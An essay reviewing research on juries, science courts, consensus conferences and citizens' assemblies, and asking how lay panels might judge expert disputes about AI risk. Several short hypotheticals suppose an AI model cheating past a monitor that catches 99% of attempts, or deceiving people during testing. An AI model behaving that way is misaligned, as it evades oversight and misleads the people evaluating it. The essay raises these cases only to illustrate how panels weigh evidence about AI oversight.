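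The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has tested judges more directly, and she reviews thirty years of her research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In one experiment, she and a colleague had judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour at work. The study was sound in some judges' materials and seriously flawed in others', for example because it had no control group of men who hadn't seen the suggestive material. Judges were about as willing to admit the testimony when the study was flawed as when it was sound.

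Lawyers who read the same materials did no better. About 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, regardless of the study's quality. In planning their cross-examination, they rarely mentioned the flaws, and they attacked the design of the good study as often as the designs of the bad ones. Relying on cross-examination to expose weak science assumes that the cross-examiner can recognise it. This is a strong argument for giving the lawyer a technical adviser, as the opponents in the reactor hearings did.

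### Real juries

The best evidence on how jurors handle experts comes from Arizona, where the courts allowed Shari Diamond and colleagues to record the deliberations of fifty civil juries. Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions to witnesses, and jurors in those trials asked experts 257 questions. Hans reports that only 5.8% of these were about the expert's credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. During deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

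Jurors try to follow the science and don't simply back the expert with the most impressive title. But their good questions don't show that they can judge the answers, which is harder. Jurors in the fifty trials asked experts about five questions per trial, so the questions may reflect how the keenest jurors think rather than how most do.

The sociologist Richard Lempert reviewed thirteen complicated trials that scholars or journalists had already examined closely, and judged eleven of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In one asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The jury therefore awarded damages to every plaintiff on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the sickest. The disease varies a lot from person to person, but the defence never called a witness to say so.

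Lempert fairly blames the lawyers for that mistake, but it also shows how much jurors depend on the parties to tell them what is missing. If one side in an AI hearing omits an important fact because it hurts their case, and the other side doesn't know it, a lay panel is unlikely to discover it.

A much larger body of evidence compares juries with judges. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in more than 3,500 trials how they would have decided the case. The judge agreed with the jury in 78% of trials, in criminal and civil cases alike. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) reports a repeat of the study in 2000 and 2001, which covered more than 300 criminal trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington and found much the same level of agreement. In most of the disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the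 judge would have convicted.

The 80% agreement rate that defenders of juries often cite is weaker support for juries than it appears. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, points out that judges and juries both convict most defendants. If they kept their current conviction rates but ignored the evidence, they would agree about 62% of the time.

Spencer also used the agreement rate to estimate accuracy. Suppose that judges and juries have the same probability *p* of reaching the right verdict, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Excluding hung juries, the rate was 80% in the 1950s trials, which gives a *p* of about 89%, and 77% in the newer trials, which gives about 87%. On these assumptions, juries get roughly one verdict in eight or nine wrong.

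Even the 89% estimate is probably optimistic, because the judge's and jury's mistakes aren't independent. Both hear the same witnesses. If a fingerprint examiner wrongly claims to be certain, both may believe it, and their shared mistake will count as agreement. If such shared influences accounted for ten percentage points of the 80% agreement rate, the estimate of accuracy would drop to about 82%.

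The equation also has a second solution, in which judges and juries agree 80% of the time but are right only 11% of the time. Nobody believes this, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the agreement figures, because two people who agree may both be wrong.

Under some stronger assumptions, Spencer estimates that juries in the newer trials convicted about a quarter of the defendants who weren't guilty, and that about one conviction in ten was wrong. These estimates are rough, and the four courts weren't a random sample. Spencer also estimates that judges were slightly more accurate overall but convicted innocent defendants more often, so replacing the jury with a judge wouldn't obviously be an improvement.

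Hans makes a better argument for juries. If difficult evidence confused jurors, they should disagree with the judge more often in complicated cases, and they don't. Eisenberg and colleagues likewise found little sign that complexity explained the disagreements. This is some reassurance about ordinary trials, but the findings of Gatowski and Kovera suggest that judges are not good at science. Hard science might therefore confuse the judge and the jury equally, and they could go on agreeing at the same rate while both became less accurate.

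### What jurors miss

Researchers can test whether people choose the right expert only if they control what the experts say, which requires a mock trial. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people in and around Princeton an hour-long video of an invented case in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. One scientist testified for the worker and another for the company.

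Cooper and colleagues made four versions of the video, changing only the worker's expert. He either had degrees from famous universities and 45 published papers or came from more obscure institutions and had published much less. He also gave the same evidence either in plain words, such as "liver disease", or in jargon, such as "hepatomegalocytosis". The company's expert was always eminent and always used jargon.

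| Worker's expert | Share finding for the worker, eminent expert | Share finding for the worker, less eminent expert |
|---|---|---|
| Used jargon | 91% | 64% |
| Used plain words | 64% | 83% |

Credentials seemed to help the worker's expert only when he was hard to understand. When he spoke plainly, he did better with weaker credentials, although that difference could easily have been due to chance. The usual interpretation is that people judge an argument on its merits when they can follow it and otherwise rely on the speaker's status.

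Psychologists and lawyers often cite this experiment, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The 91% was 11 people out of 12, and the 64% must have been 10 out of 16, which is nearer 63%. Cooper and colleagues report that chance would produce such a difference about one time in a thousand, but a standard exact test on those numbers gives about one time in eleven. Their other measures do point the same way. For example, people who heard the jargon put the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer at 96% on average if the expert was eminent and 49% if he wasn't.

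Jurors did not simply side with the better-qualified expert. When the worker's expert was presented as eminent, he was only as well qualified as the company's expert, yet nearly everyone who heard him use jargon sided with him. Most people still sided with him when he was less eminent than his opponent. The jurors also never discussed the case or heard either expert cross-examined, which might have made them think harder about the substance.

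Kovera's experiments with mock jurors are more worrying because they concern basic scientific reasoning. In several of them, jurors overlooked the same flaws that judges and lawyers had missed, including the lack of a control group. This fits survey figures that Hans cites, which show that only 60% of American adults can explain why a study should have a control group and half can recognise a scientific hypothesis.

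Many people also have trouble with probabilities. Suppose an expert says that a defendant matches the DNA found at a crime scene, and that 1% of the population would match it. In a city of 100,000 people, about 1,000 would match, so the DNA alone leaves the defendant as one suspect among a thousand. One mistake is to conclude that there is a 99% chance the defendant is guilty. The opposite mistake is to ignore the DNA, which has ruled out about 99,000 people. The right approach is to combine it with the other evidence, such as whether the defendant was in the city that day. People also find a "0.001" chance of a coincidental match more impressive than "1 in 1,000", though the two are equal.

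A panel hearing evidence about AI could easily make the same mistake. If a monitor catches 99% of a model's attempts to cheat and raises no alarm, a juror may conclude that there is a 99% chance the model is behaving well. The juror can't work out that chance without some idea of how often the model tries to cheat. A model that makes a million attempts will get away with about ten thousand of them.

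People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge research. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one that found it deters murder and one that didn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and after reading both, the groups disagreed more than before. A later study found the same bias in law students and state judges. Knowing more science may not help, since Dan Kahan and colleagues found that more scientifically literate people were more biased about climate change.

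Most jurors have no strong opinions about PCBs, but many people now have opinions about AI. The organisers of a hearing could ask potential panel members about their views and choose a balanced group, but each member could still favour evidence that supported their own views.

### Whether an opponent helps

An opposing expert could bring jurors closer to the truth by making them better at telling good science from bad, so that they trust a flawed study less and a sound one about as much as before. But the expert could also just make them doubt sound and flawed studies alike, which would not help them judge the evidence correctly.

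In 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise a flawed study. Members of the public read about a trial in which the defence expert relied on either a good study or a bad one. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the first expert's methods. The opposing testimony made people more sceptical of expert testimony even when the original study was good. It didn't make them better at identifying the bad study, though Hans notes that they did see some difference in quality between the two studies.

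If the mere presence of an opposing expert is enough to create doubt, an adversarial hearing will itself produce false balance, because the losing side in a scientific dispute can usually find somebody with a doctorate to testify for it. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, could have created doubt just by calling a witness, even without a good argument.

Other experiments look more encouraging at first. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that an opposing expert could cancel out the effect of a prosecution expert's fingerprint evidence by saying either that the print was too poor to identify anyone or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who spoke more generally about methods and error rates had less effect. In a 2024 study by Garrett and colleagues, a defence expert who described research on the limits of firearms examination reduced the influence of the prosecution's firearms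 examiner.

But these results are compatible with Levett and Kovera's. They show that an opponent can weaken an expert's influence, which is desirable only if the expert deserves less. To show that jurors had learned something, a study would have to find that the same opponent reduces a good expert's influence less than a bad expert's.

How the opposing expert argues seems to matter. In a 2015 experiment, Kovera and a colleague had the opposing expert use a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and explain why it undermined the other expert's conclusion. This time the jurors did get better at telling good research from bad. Cross-examination has a mixed record too. A well-informed cross-examiner helped jurors notice that a control group was missing, but not that a test was unreliable or didn't measure what it was supposed to.

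That last failure would matter in a hearing about AI safety tests. Experts who answer questions side by side, as in Australia, might do better than a cross-examiner, but only if one of them goes through the problem slowly enough for the judges to follow.

In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard one expert with strong research and another with weak research. All of them heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials, and half also heard one about the flaws in the weaker expert's research. Individual jurors were more likely to side with the stronger expert if they heard about the flaws or if they generally enjoyed thinking hard.

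During deliberation, jurors who already favoured the right side were more likely to bring their jury round to it if they talked more about credentials than about the research. It is easier to persuade somebody that an expert is well qualified than to explain a confounded experiment. This tactic helped here because the jurors using it were right. Presumably a juror who had picked the wrong expert could use it too, so deliberation will help only if enough jurors understand the research to begin with.

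### Debates with a known answer

AI researchers have built a simpler version of the same test. They want to know whether people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having two of the systems argue, and they need questions with known answers to measure whether this works.

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges answer multiple-choice questions about short stories they weren't allowed to read. Two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it. Other judges talked to a single adviser, who had instructions to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges got 84% of the questions right after a debate and 74% with the single adviser. When the researchers replaced the human debaters with AI, the advantage disappeared, possibly because the AI systems of the time weren't very good at debating.

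A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues used better AI debaters. Human judges in their experiment got 88% of the answers right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Debaters who were better at persuading judges also led them to the truth more often. That is hopeful, because in a contest between advocates the more persuasive side might win whether or not it is right.

Debate doesn't always help lay judges. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading short arguments for two possible answers, with or without rebuttals, didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Later, in 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged these claims more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after talking to one, but the benefit was larger for those who already held mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

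These experiments are better evidence for adversarial hearings than any of the mock trials, because they measure accuracy directly and compare having an opponent with not having one. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because a lone adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is fairly easy to beat. An honest expert with no client might do better than either a lone adviser or two opposed ones.

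More importantly, the answer to every question in the short-story experiments was in the text. If one debater misread a passage, the other could quote it, and the judge could see who was right. Some disputes about AI can be settled the same way. If a company claims that its model never tried to deceive anyone during testing, a critic with access to the logs can quote any conversation in which it did. But nobody can quote a passage that settles how a much more capable system will behave in ten years. The experiments therefore support using debate for questions about the record, but provide little evidence that it would work for the forecasts that Koçak and colleagues found at the root of many disagreements.

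### Neutral science panels

Courts can also appoint their own experts. The biggest test of this idea came in the 1990s, when tens of thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants. Many claimed that leaking silicone had caused connective tissue or immune system diseases. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares two panels that judges set up to examine the science.

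Robert Jones, a federal judge in Oregon with about seventy of the cases, wanted help deciding whether to admit the plaintiffs' experts. He appointed four advisers in different fields. They watched the experts testify or studied the videotaped arguments, then wrote separate reports. The lawyers could question the advisers about their reports. The process took about four months and cost $76,000.

Three of the four advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' case. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used sound reasoning and methods. Jones nevertheless excluded those epidemiologists' testimony on other grounds, and believed the four reports together supported the same conclusion. He may have been right, but the case shows that a non-expert still has to decide what to do when advisers disagree.

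Sam Pointer, the judge in Alabama who managed the pretrial stage of about 27,000 breast implant cases, wanted testimony that courts across the country could use. He appointed a panel of four experts, one each in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and toxicology. He asked them whether the published research gave a scientific basis for saying that implants caused the diseases at issue, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their answer. The second question would be a good one for any panel on AI, because the experts would have to say how much of their conclusion is their own judgment.

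The panel reported in November 1998. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, and the other three experts found little or nothing in their own fields to support the plaintiffs. Lawyers for both sides then questioned the four experts on video for eight days, so that juries could see the cross-examination as well as the conclusions.

In the 1976 science court, the neutral scientists would have been the judges. Here they were witnesses, and the lawyers for the two sides attacked them rather than each other's experts. This was a clever way to combine independence with cross-examination, because nobody on the panel was trying to win, but lawyers who badly wanted to find mistakes could still look for them.

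Pointer's panel was also slow and expensive. It took three years and cost about $1 million, plus more than $1 million for lawyers to represent the experts. One panel member, who ran a medical school, had asked one of the implant companies to help pay for a conference on an unrelated subject. The plaintiffs' lawyers found out and tried to disqualify the member, and the press reported the story. Pointer accepted that the instructions had been unclear and that the work was unbiased, but he let the lawyers question the member about it at length.

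Such conflicts would be much harder to avoid in AI, where companies employ or fund many of the leading researchers and other researchers own shares in those companies. Hooper and colleagues recommend a written questionnaire about conflicts of interest and a procedure for reporting new ones. They also say courts should use such panels only in extraordinary cases, partly because suitable experts are hard to find.

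Hooper and colleagues report that both panels' conclusions were consistent with the later findings of independent scientific panels, and that the national report seemed to encourage settlements. The panels probably succeeded in large part because, by 1998, epidemiologists could compare women who had implants with women who didn't. An equally careful panel on AI catastrophe would have no such comparison to make, although it could make one to assess how well safety training works on existing models.

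The requests for a panel also fit Mazur's observation that the losing side is usually keener on a hearing. One of the manufacturers proposed a national panel in 1994, and Pointer declined. Two years later, as judges in Oregon and New York were starting to doubt the plaintiffs' science, the plaintiffs asked for one and the defendants objected. One plaintiffs' lawyer called the panel "our last chance to keep the right to jury trials alive."

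### Choosing and equipping the jury

In The Regulatory Review's *Use Specialized Juries in AI Litigation*, the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that courts should revive juries of people with specialised knowledge, because ordinary jurors can't be expected to understand how AI models work or why they produce false information. In 1394, a jury of cooks and fishmongers tried someone accused of selling bad food, and a Delaware law still lets judges appoint a special jury in complex civil cases.

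Frazier also cites a 1980 federal appeals court ruling that parties may lose their right to a jury if their case is too complicated for one to decide rationally. Few other courts have adopted that rule, and Frazier's claim that AI cases would usually qualify seems too strong. A jury might not need to know how an AI model works to decide whether a company broke a promise about safety. Lempert observed something similar in a trade secrets case. The chemistry seemed to baffle the jurors, but nearly all of them had sensible views on the verdict, because deciding fairly didn't require a chemist's understanding.

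Hans and the law professor Michael Saks warn against special juries. Experts have biases too, one may dominate the others, and a specialised jury is likely to be less diverse. In two mock jury experiments, people on diverse juries made more high-quality contributions to the discussion. Specialists may also have made up their minds already, as Talbott warned about the science court's judges. Twelve machine-learning engineers would understand the evidence much better than twelve members of the public, but the verdict might depend mainly on which engineers the organisers picked.

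An easier remedy is to give ordinary jurors better tools. In 1993 the Arizona judge Michael Dann proposed letting jurors take notes, question witnesses, and hear about the relevant law at the start of the trial instead of the end. Many courts expected jurors to listen without taking notes or asking questions, which would make a technical subject like statistics hard to learn.

Hans, Dann and colleagues tested some of these ideas in a mock trial about DNA from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. Jurors watched an hour-long video with two opposed experts. Some could take notes or ask questions. Others got a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist that guided them through the decision. The notebooks and checklists improved jurors' understanding. Taking notes and asking questions didn't, although other studies have found that they often do. This may be because the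 trial was so short that jurors had little time to forget anything.

The jurors also understood the science better after deliberating. Those with less formal education understood it less at first and gained the most. Cooper's mock jurors decided alone, but a real jury can use whatever its best-informed member knows, and larger juries are more likely to include someone well informed. Hans cites research finding that twelve-person juries establish the facts better than six-person juries, and that juries discuss the evidence more thoroughly when their verdict must be unanimous.

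Background teaching before the trial might also help, if the parties can agree on what to teach. In one small study, an official video introducing jurors to the patent system greatly improved their knowledge, but some patent lawyers complained that it favoured the patent office. An introduction to AI would be far more contentious. One side would object even to a sentence about whether language models "want" anything, so both sides would need to approve the text, as they would a list of agreed facts.

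Suppose an AI company tells a lay panel that a new training method has stopped its model from cheating. Going by the Arizona trials, the panel would ask sensible questions about why the method worked and how the company knew, but might well not notice that the company never tested an otherwise identical model trained without the method. A critic would have a better chance of teaching them something by showing step by step what the missing test might have found than by mentioning the omission in passing, which could leave them distrusting everybody. A checklist that included the question "Compared with what?" might work even without the critic.

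If a judge heard the same evidence and agreed with the panel, that would add little reason to believe the verdict, since the judge could have missed the same thing. Measuring the panel's accuracy directly, as the debate experiments do, would be more informative. The organisers could have the two sides also argue a few questions about tests that someone has already run but not published, and see how often the panel gets them right.

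## Lay panels that question the experts themselves

Trial jurors have to rely on the evidence the lawyers present. Arizona lets them send a witness written questions, but they can't ask for a different witness, and they rarely give reasons for their verdict. Lay panels on public policy have more control. Their members question the experts directly, sometimes help to choose them, and write their own findings. For example, a member can ask whether a company compared its new method with anything, and keep asking until somebody gives a clear answer.

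This control might offset some weaknesses of trial juries, though panel members usually know no more science than jurors do. New panels can draw on plenty of experience, as DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* puts the number of such exercises worldwide at over 1,000.

### The citizens' jury

The American Ned Crosby came up with the citizens' jury in the 1970s and founded the Jefferson Center, which developed it. According to Pekkonen's *Citizens Juries*, a guide to which Crosby contributed, Peter Dienel was working on nearly the same idea in Germany, and the two men did not hear of each other for about a decade.

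The organisers first raise money, preferably from several sources, so that nobody suspects a funder of buying the verdict. They appoint an oversight panel of people with different interests in the issue to watch for unfairness. Then they draw names at random and fill quotas for characteristics such as age, race and occupation, so that the jury resembles its community. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* recommends 15 to 24 jurors, enough for a range of opinions but few enough that quieter people get to speak.

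The jury usually sits for three to six days, beginning with an overview of the subject. Some witnesses explain the background and others argue for a position, but all must leave plenty of time for questions and keep their answers short. Moderators show jurors how to look for bias and stop anyone from taking over the discussion. Jurors say every day whether the staff are being fair. At the end, they write recommendations in their own words and present them in public.

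Having some witnesses who only explain the background is an improvement on a trial, where jurors often have to learn the basics from the two people with the strongest reasons to slant them. But the panel's jurors have limited control over the witness list. Pekkonen writes that they "call and cross-examine witnesses", yet also advises the organisers to select a balanced set of experts beforehand. Jurors can therefore question a witness closely without learning that a better one was available.

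A citizens' jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh shows how much the organisers matter. In 2001 it considered a government plan to modernise farming, partly with genetically modified crops, and questioned officials, academics and an agrochemical company. Its main organiser was the Coalition in Defence of Diversity, and its jurors came from communities of small and marginal farmers. The jurors agreed that communities should control their own resources. Their conclusion is good evidence of what small farmers wanted, which the government needed to know, but weak evidence about whether the crops would have worked.

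### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body founded in the 1980s, gave lay people an earlier say by adapting a method for assessing technology in American health care into the consensus conference. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes these conferences step by step.

The board recruits 14 to 16 citizens and a planning committee of six to eight specialists. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares a briefing that the committee must approve. The citizens then meet, over two weekends according to Perko (2025), to draft their questions and choose experts from the committee's list. The experts answer in public at the conference. The citizens then write a joint document, which the board sends to politicians and others with a stake in the issue. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, the Danish parliament decided not to fund work on animals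 in a research programme.

Involve's *Consensus Conference* says the panel has more control over subject matter and witnesses than is common in citizens' juries. Having the panel write the questions first is probably the most valuable part, because the experts then have to address what worries the panel instead of what they themselves find interesting. The specialists on the planning committee still have a lot of influence, since they approve the briefing and suggest the experts. Denmark reduced the danger of capture by spreading control of its Board of Technology. Co-Intelligence Institute's *The Danish Board of Technology* lists trade unions and employers among the groups that recommended the board's governors.

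The joint document can hide disagreement, as a committee report can, unless the panel publishes dissents or records how many members supported each finding.

### Economists in front of a lay panel

The May 2003 conference that Blok studied came unusually close to an adversarial hearing. It dealt with environmental economics, which puts a price on things like clean water so that governments can compare their value with the cost of protecting them. Denmark's government had recently embraced the method and backed a new institute under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmentalists distrusted. Nine of the nineteen experts who testified were economists, and the others included natural scientists, political scientists, a conservationist and an environmental sociologist.

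The most revealing argument was about the discount rate, which determines how much less a future harm counts than a present one. At 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today. At zero, it counts in full, so the choice of rate can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero. Economists had to defend a higher one, and in doing so showed that they didn't agree on what it should be. The panel noted in its findings that they "seem to disagree amongst themselves".

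A hearing is supposed to expose disagreements like this one. A government report could have used a single rate throughout, and few readers would have known that another economist might have used a different one. The disagreement got on record only because an opponent understood the calculations well enough to bring it out and the panel was free to write its own findings.

The panel accepted the method as a useful tool, provided that economists stated their uncertainties publicly, experts from other fields checked the work, and politicians made the ethical choices. Blok suspects that the framing contributed to this qualified approval. The board had deliberately avoided a for-or-against debate, and its briefing began by assuming that environmental economics would become more influential, so rejecting the method outright would have looked unrealistic. The panel's answer still seems sensible,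 but it shows how a briefing can influence a panel even if everything in it is true.

Parts of the sociologist's testimony reappeared in the findings almost word for word. She might have had the best arguments, or the panel might have borrowed her words because she sounded authoritative. The panel's discussions were private and no record of them exists, so Blok couldn't tell which, and had to infer from the final text whom the panel had believed. The panel at least didn't defer to the largest group of experts, the economists, who fared worse. The conservationist and the speaker on ethics seem to have had less influence than the two critics who could discuss the technical details.

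For a hearing on AI, that suggests choosing critics who know how the systems work. It also suggests recording the panel's discussions for researchers, as the Arizona courts did, even if some members then speak less freely.

### Pamuk's science court

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, wants to combine the lay panel with Kantrowitz's opposed experts. One reason is the US response to swine flu in 1976, the year of the science court task force. According to Pamuk's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, the head of the US disease control agency wanted to vaccinate everybody, and telephoned the members of his advisory committee to make sure they wouldn't object. Forty million Americans got the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and researchers linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. An inquiry found that the scientists had been overconfident and that the committee had suppressed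 dissent for the sake of consensus.

Her science court would begin with a petition on a policy question with a large scientific component, such as whether to impose a strict pandemic lockdown. The petitioners would argue one side, with some public funding. Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* explains that the court's own staff would take the other side and recruit scientists to support it. The scientists would cross-examine each other, and a randomly selected jury would question them all, deliberate and choose one of the two policies.

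| Format | Who sets the question | Who picks the experts | Who questions them | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | The parties and the judge | The parties, if the judge admits them | Mostly the lawyers | A verdict, usually without reasons |
| Citizens' jury | The organisers | Mostly the organisers | The jurors | Recommendations in the jurors' own words |
| Consensus conference | The board picks the topic and the panel writes the questions | The panel, from the committee's list | The panel | A joint document |
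| Pamuk's science court | The petitioners | The petitioners and the court's staff | Opposing scientists and the jury | A choice between two policies |

Pamuk wants citizens to judge the debate without joining it, because a lay person who argues directly with a scientist will usually lose, even when the lay person is right. Citizens can judge a scientist's claims more easily when another scientist is there to find the mistakes.

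Kantrowitz wanted the court to rule only on facts and leave policy to elected officials. In Page 99 Test (2022), a blog about new books, Pamuk calls his version "elitist and technocratic". Her main objection is that scientists make value judgments long before an official sees their results. Levie (2024), in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, discusses the Imperial College model that predicted 500,000 COVID-19 deaths in Britain if the government did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour. The model didn't count depression, missed operations or domestic violence. Judges limited to the facts might check the predicted death toll without asking why the modellers had left out other harms.

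Scientists also have to decide how much evidence is enough, as Cranor pointed out about chemicals and cancer. In *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (Kempf, 2021), Pamuk gives the example of AIDS activists in the 1980s who challenged the design of drug trials because they thought the people whose lives were at stake should have more say in how much uncertainty to accept. She also describes scientists who told sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, that the effects of nuclear fallout would pass in about three weeks. The effects lasted longer because the local soil wasn't the kind the scientists had assumed. The farmers couldn't have explained the mistake, but they could see that something was wrong, and nobody had included them in the decision.

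These examples show that citizens should be able to challenge the scientists' assumptions, but not that a jury should give a single verdict on both the science and the policy. Suppose a jury votes to stop companies from training larger AI models. Some jurors may think a loss of control is likely, while others think the chance is one in a thousand and still too high. The minister can't tell which view prevailed, and so won't know whether reassuring new evidence should change the policy. Jurors could consider everything Pamuk wants them to and still write down what they believe about the facts before they vote.

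### What her critics say

Levie worries that a science court would lend legitimacy to extreme views, much as the power-line scientists feared that a hearing would lend credibility to Marino. Pamuk replies that such views spread anyway, and may spread further if there is no respectable place to expose them. Her reply assumes that exposure works reliably, but in Levett and Kovera's mock trial, an opposing expert made jurors doubt sound research as well as flawed research. Pamuk's design also requires the court's staff to oppose every petition, including those that most scientists would support. The staff would then have to find someone to argue the weak side, which would create false balance.

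Another critic, Szafrański (2022), in *Book Review*, challenges Pamuk's evidence that lay people are competent, which relies heavily on Kalven and Zeisel's finding that judges usually agree with juries. Szafrański replies that agreement about whether one person committed a crime is weak evidence of how a jury would handle a lockdown, which already bitterly divides the public. This seems right, but Pamuk's argument has a bigger problem, because a judge and jury can agree and both be wrong.

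Szafrański also doubts that politics can be a matter of finding the right balance. Someone who rejects the state's authority to impose a lockdown won't accept a verdict from a court the same state runs. The Minnesota farmers might have agreed. But a hearing can be useful without satisfying everyone, particularly if many people are undecided.

Pamuk doesn't want the verdict to be binding, because a few unelected people would then overrule everyone else. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues more generally that giving such panels the power to decide would make the political system less legitimate. As a compromise, Pamuk suggests that a government that rejects a verdict might have to hold another science court. This would make it harder to ignore a jury, but it would also give a minister who disliked the first verdict a chance to get a different one.

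In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, the interviewer asks how people who can't tell a virus from a bacterium could judge a policy on infectious disease. Pamuk agrees that better scientific literacy would be "critical". That is a big concession, because science courts can't wait for schools to improve. The notebooks and checklists that helped mock jurors are probably a more realistic remedy.

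Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?* argues that science courts and citizens' juries could reduce public distrust of scientists. But as Levie says, it is still unclear whether Pamuk's ideas will work.

### Changing minds and getting facts right

People on these panels often change their minds. Pekkonen summarises a study of a citizens' jury on how to manage a hotly contested road in Far North Queensland, Australia, in which the jurors' preferences changed considerably and moved towards consensus. The researchers, Niemeyer and Blamey, concluded that reasons had come to matter more to the jurors than the symbols that dominated the public argument.

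But people can also converge on a mistake, and a panel that heard only one side would probably converge faster. Someone has to check what a panel wrote to find out whether it got the facts right.

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which grew out of Crosby's citizens' jury, is the best-known example. The state's voters decide many laws by referendum, and since 2010 panels of about two dozen randomly selected voters have reviewed some of the proposals. Over several days, panel members question independent experts and the campaigns on both sides, then write a one-page statement that the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet. John Gastil, who studies political communication, and his colleagues judged the statements largely accurate and found that reading one improved voters' knowledge of the proposal.

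Gastil had argued for citizen panels before Oregon adopted them, so a check by a sceptic would be stronger evidence. Still, the finding is plausible, because each campaign has good reason to point out false claims that help the other. Many of the claims are also fairly easy to check, since a panel can read the proposed law to see what it would ban and ask a budget official what it would cost. Like the debate experiments, the Oregon panels therefore give some reason to trust lay people with questions about the record, but much less reason to trust them with forecasts.

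The public doesn't automatically learn what a panel learns. In 2004 a citizens' assembly of about 160 people in British Columbia, Canada, held public hearings, received more than 1,600 written submissions and recommended a new voting system. The proposal failed to reach the required 60% in two referendums. Voters might have agreed with the assembly if they had heard the same evidence, or the assembly might have become unrepresentative by spending so long on the subject.

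### Panels on AI

In November 2025, forty people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers had sent letters to 7,000 people chosen at random. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them, about 2.5% of those invited, were willing and able to attend. These volunteers had more education than the other respondents, and fewer of them were on the political right. A weighted draw partly corrected this, and the final group was much closer to a cross-section of the public than the worried audience at the Harvard event.

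Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory talk, and two members of the Swiss parliament joined a discussion. On the second day, Salathé and Olga Baranova, from the organisation CH++, were among the experts who gave presentations and took questions from members. The EPFL AI Center describes no session in which experts with opposing views questioned each other, so members apparently did not see experts test each other's claims.

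The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, help for people who lose their jobs and a label for human-made work. None deals directly with catastrophic risk, although 63% of those who answered the questionnaire had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself in the preamble to their report. They may have cared more about other problems, or heard too little about loss of control to write a proposal on it.

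On average, members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. Among other things, they proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. This doesn't show that the hosts manipulated anyone, because the public already trusted universities far more than technology companies. But an assembly with different hosts might have reached a different conclusion, and without a second panel nobody can tell how much the choice of speakers mattered.

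The members themselves rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and gave the facilitators 9.7 for taking opposing arguments into account. These scores are reassuring about how the staff behaved, but they are weaker evidence that the information was balanced, since someone who has never heard the best argument for a position won't notice that it is missing. They are also weak evidence about whether some people dominated the discussion. The organisers ran an exercise to make members aware of unequal speaking time, but a person who talked too much might still rate the discussion as fair.

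The same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a much larger online exercise about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that they read a briefing, discussed it in small groups and put questions to experts. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on the project, and academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. *People Shaping AI* mentions expert panels but doesn't describe any debate between opponents, and the exercise wasn't about catastrophic risk.

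Framing is a particular problem with AI because most people have never seen the systems they are asked to discuss. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* examines a citizens' jury on AI in the design of energy infrastructure. The organisers used speculative fiction and AI-generated pictures to help jurors imagine the technology, then studied how these methods had affected what jurors could discuss. In a jury on catastrophic risk, a fictional story about a rogue machine could easily lead to a different verdict than a fictional story about a cure for cancer.

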